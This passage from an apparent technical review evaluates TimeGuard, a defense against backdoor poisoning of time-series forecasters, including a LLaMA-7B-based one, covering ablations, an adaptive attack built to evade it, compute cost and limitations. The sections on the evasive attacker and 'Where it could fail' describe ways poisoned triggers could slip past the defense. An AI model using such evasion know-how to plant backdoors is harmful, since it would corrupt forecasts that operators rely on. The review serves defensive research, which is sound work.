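| Without either starting filter | 0.852 | 0.799 |
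| Pool grown by loss alone | 0.607 | 0.586 |

(They also ran these tests against the Manhattan attack, but three of the SimpleTM results there are identical to FEDformer's to the last digit, so at least one set is probably a copying error.)

Selecting whole windows makes the defense useless, which supports the idea of channel-level signal dilution. A shortage of clean windows doesn't explain the failure. By the earlier count, only about 18% of windows contribute to learning the backdoor, and the final pool excludes half of all windows. Whole-window selection could therefore have excluded all the harmful ones, but it evidently failed to identify them.

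The evidence on training loss is more mixed than the averages suggest:

| Pool grown by loss alone | FEDformer | SimpleTM | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.485 | 0.889 | 0.448 |
| BackTime | 0.454 | 0.776 | 0.529 |

Training loss alone nearly keeps poisoned data out of the pool on SimpleTM, but on FEDformer and TimesNet the distance rule is needed too. Training-loss degeneration therefore depends on the network and is not inherent to forecasting. It may also depend on whether each channel is scored separately, since ABL, which scores whole windows, reached only 0.512 and 0.587 on SimpleTM in the same two tests. Growing the pool by loss alone also raised clean error by 12% to 14% on average, so the distance rule helps ordinary forecasts too, possibly by keeping more varied windows in the pool.

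Removing both starting filters worsens the result by less than 0.02, although Nguyen and colleagues call them critical. The choice of undefended model can shift the result by much more, 0.09. On these numbers, a defender could leave out the backcaster, which is the most original part of TimeGuard. The first pool may not matter much because 90 epochs of reselection follow it.

In another variant, TimeGuard replaced the correlation between readings with the distance between features from TS2Vec, a network that learns general-purpose descriptions of time series. This variant did worse on Weather under BackTime, where FDER fell from 0.874 to 0.833, and training TS2Vec alone took about 80,000 seconds.

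### Harder tests

Poisoning every channel removes the clean neighbours that channel-wise training relies on. TimeGuard still scored 0.748 on PEMS03 under BackTime, compared with 0.690 for PDB. This fits the clustering idea, because each poisoned channel contains near-copies of the same pattern whether or not its neighbours are clean. TimeGuard's weakest result was on SimpleTM, where MAE_P reached only 13.9, compared with 36.6 when 30% of the channels were poisoned, so part of the backdoor probably survived.

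The largest forecaster tested, AutoTimes built on the seven-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-7B, gave one of the best results. TimeGuard scored 0.899 and PDB scored 0.847. Training took about the same time with both, and TimeGuard raised clean error less.

TimeGuard's published FDER against BadTime, the attack on long-range forecasters, is 0.847, which looks like a mistake. The scores for all three forecasters are the same as those for FreqBack and don't follow from the errors printed beside them. Recalculated from those errors, the average is 0.726, barely above PDB's 0.715. Both defenses left MAE_P between 37 and 40 on every forecaster. TimeGuard's main advantage was in ordinary forecasts, where its error was 11% below the undefended model's. The test also gave the attacker less power than BadTime's own threat model does, because the attacker only poisoned the data and didn't control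 the training.

TimeGuard also beat PDB on two other kinds of data, scoring 0.831 against 0.739 on hourly bike rentals and 0.777 against 0.667 on daily exchange rates. However, clean error on the exchange rates rose by more than 11%.

### An attacker who knows the defense

Nguyen and colleagues also built a version of BackTime to evade TimeGuard. Its trigger generator gets a reward if a backcaster can reconstruct the trigger from the target pattern, and a penalty if its poisoned windows resemble one another.

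TimeGuard's FDER fell from 0.808 to 0.744, so the defense weakened but held. SimpleTM suffered most, with MAE_P falling from 36.6 to 22.4.

The designers add that the evasive attack was slightly less accurate than the original, which they take as support for the theorem, since the attacker had to give up some similarity. The undefended MAE_P values make this doubtful:

| Attack on undefended models | FEDformer | SimpleTM | TimesNet | Average |
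|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime, main comparison | 10.8 | 9.1 | 22.7 | 14.2 |
| BackTime, runs for the drift experiment | 13.6 | 8.2 | 21.3 | 14.4 |
| Evasive version | 13.8 | 10.7 | 21.5 | 15.3 |

On FEDformer and TimesNet, the evasive attack was almost as effective as BackTime was in its second set of runs. It was clearly less effective only on SimpleTM. If varying the triggers barely weakens the attack on some networks, a more determined attacker might vary them more.

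This attacker also did not try to evade much of TimeGuard. The generator kept the same target template, which alone makes poisoned windows similar to one another, because the future half of the window gets more than half the weight in the distance. An attacker who also varied the template, or who kept the loss on poisoned windows low for a model without the backdoor, would be a harder test.

### Training time

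Training with TimeGuard on PEMS03 took 3,372 seconds on average, 1.58 times as long as ordinary training and 10% longer than with PDB. TimeGuard does not slow forecasting after training.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of channels and windows. Comparing every pair of training windows in every PEMS03 channel takes about 44 billion correlations. GBA, a traffic dataset with 2,352 channels and 35,040 time steps, would need about 520 billion if 60% of it is training data. TimeGuard reduces the work by finding each window's neighbours once and reusing them, but training on GBA still took more than six hours, 3.5 times as long as usual. Its average FDER on GBA was 0.698, against 0.622 for PDB. On SimpleTM, it scored lower than PDB (0.566 against 0.612) and raised clean error by more than a fifth.

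### Where it could fail

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the neighbour distance is designed by hand and may become unreliable when the data's behaviour changes over time. In their main test of this, they shifted the scale, mean or trend of PEMS03, and TimeGuard's FDER stayed between 0.751 and 0.806. But they shifted only the test data, and TimeGuard uses the distance only during training, so the shifts could not have affected it. The exchange-rate data is a more relevant test because its behaviour changes over 26 years of records. TimeGuard's scores there were mixed, above 0.9 on FEDformer and SimpleTM but only 0.518 on TimesNet.

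The second, more basic limitation is that when the trigger and target look like common clean movements, such as a steady rise, the defender must either discard many genuine windows or keep some poison. So far this problem is mostly theoretical. On PEMS03, TimeGuard did slightly better against a rising target pattern than against the default cone, with FDERs from 0.834 to 0.872. Its weakest results were against an up-then-down pattern, with an FDER of 0.709 under BackTime.

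The delayed attack by Liu and colleagues could exploit TimeGuard's weighting by distance more directly. TimeGuard gives less than 1% of its weight to steps six or more away from the start of the forecast, so a false surge that begins half an hour into a one-hour traffic forecast would have little effect on it. Sliding windows would bring that surge to the centre of other windows, but the model doesn't learn the delayed link from those windows. Nguyen and colleagues cite this attack but didn't test it.

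They suggest improvements such as training features specifically for this task, learning from the untrusted windows instead of ignoring them, and using relations between channels to find the corrupted ones. The last could help with small datasets like ETTm1 if, for instance, a false change in oil temperature doesn't fit the recorded load.

### Other defenses designed for time series in 2026

TimeGuard requires control of the training, so it can't help someone who receives an already trained forecaster. The other defenses designed for forecasters in 2026 cover that case: TrojanScope and the trigger searches that Kotowski and colleagues describe from the spacecraft competition.

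An operator who retrains a forecaster regularly could train it with TimeGuard and then search the result for a trigger. Nobody seems to have tried this. The search would need some adaptation, because the attacks in TimeGuard's tests don't copy the trigger into the forecast. Testing TimeGuard on the competition's backdoors would be easier. Their triggers repeat at regular intervals in three channels, so poisoned windows should have very close neighbours, and TimeGuard ought to find them if its distance is recentred on the longer windows. A failure would be informative because the people who made those backdoors had no part in designing the defense.
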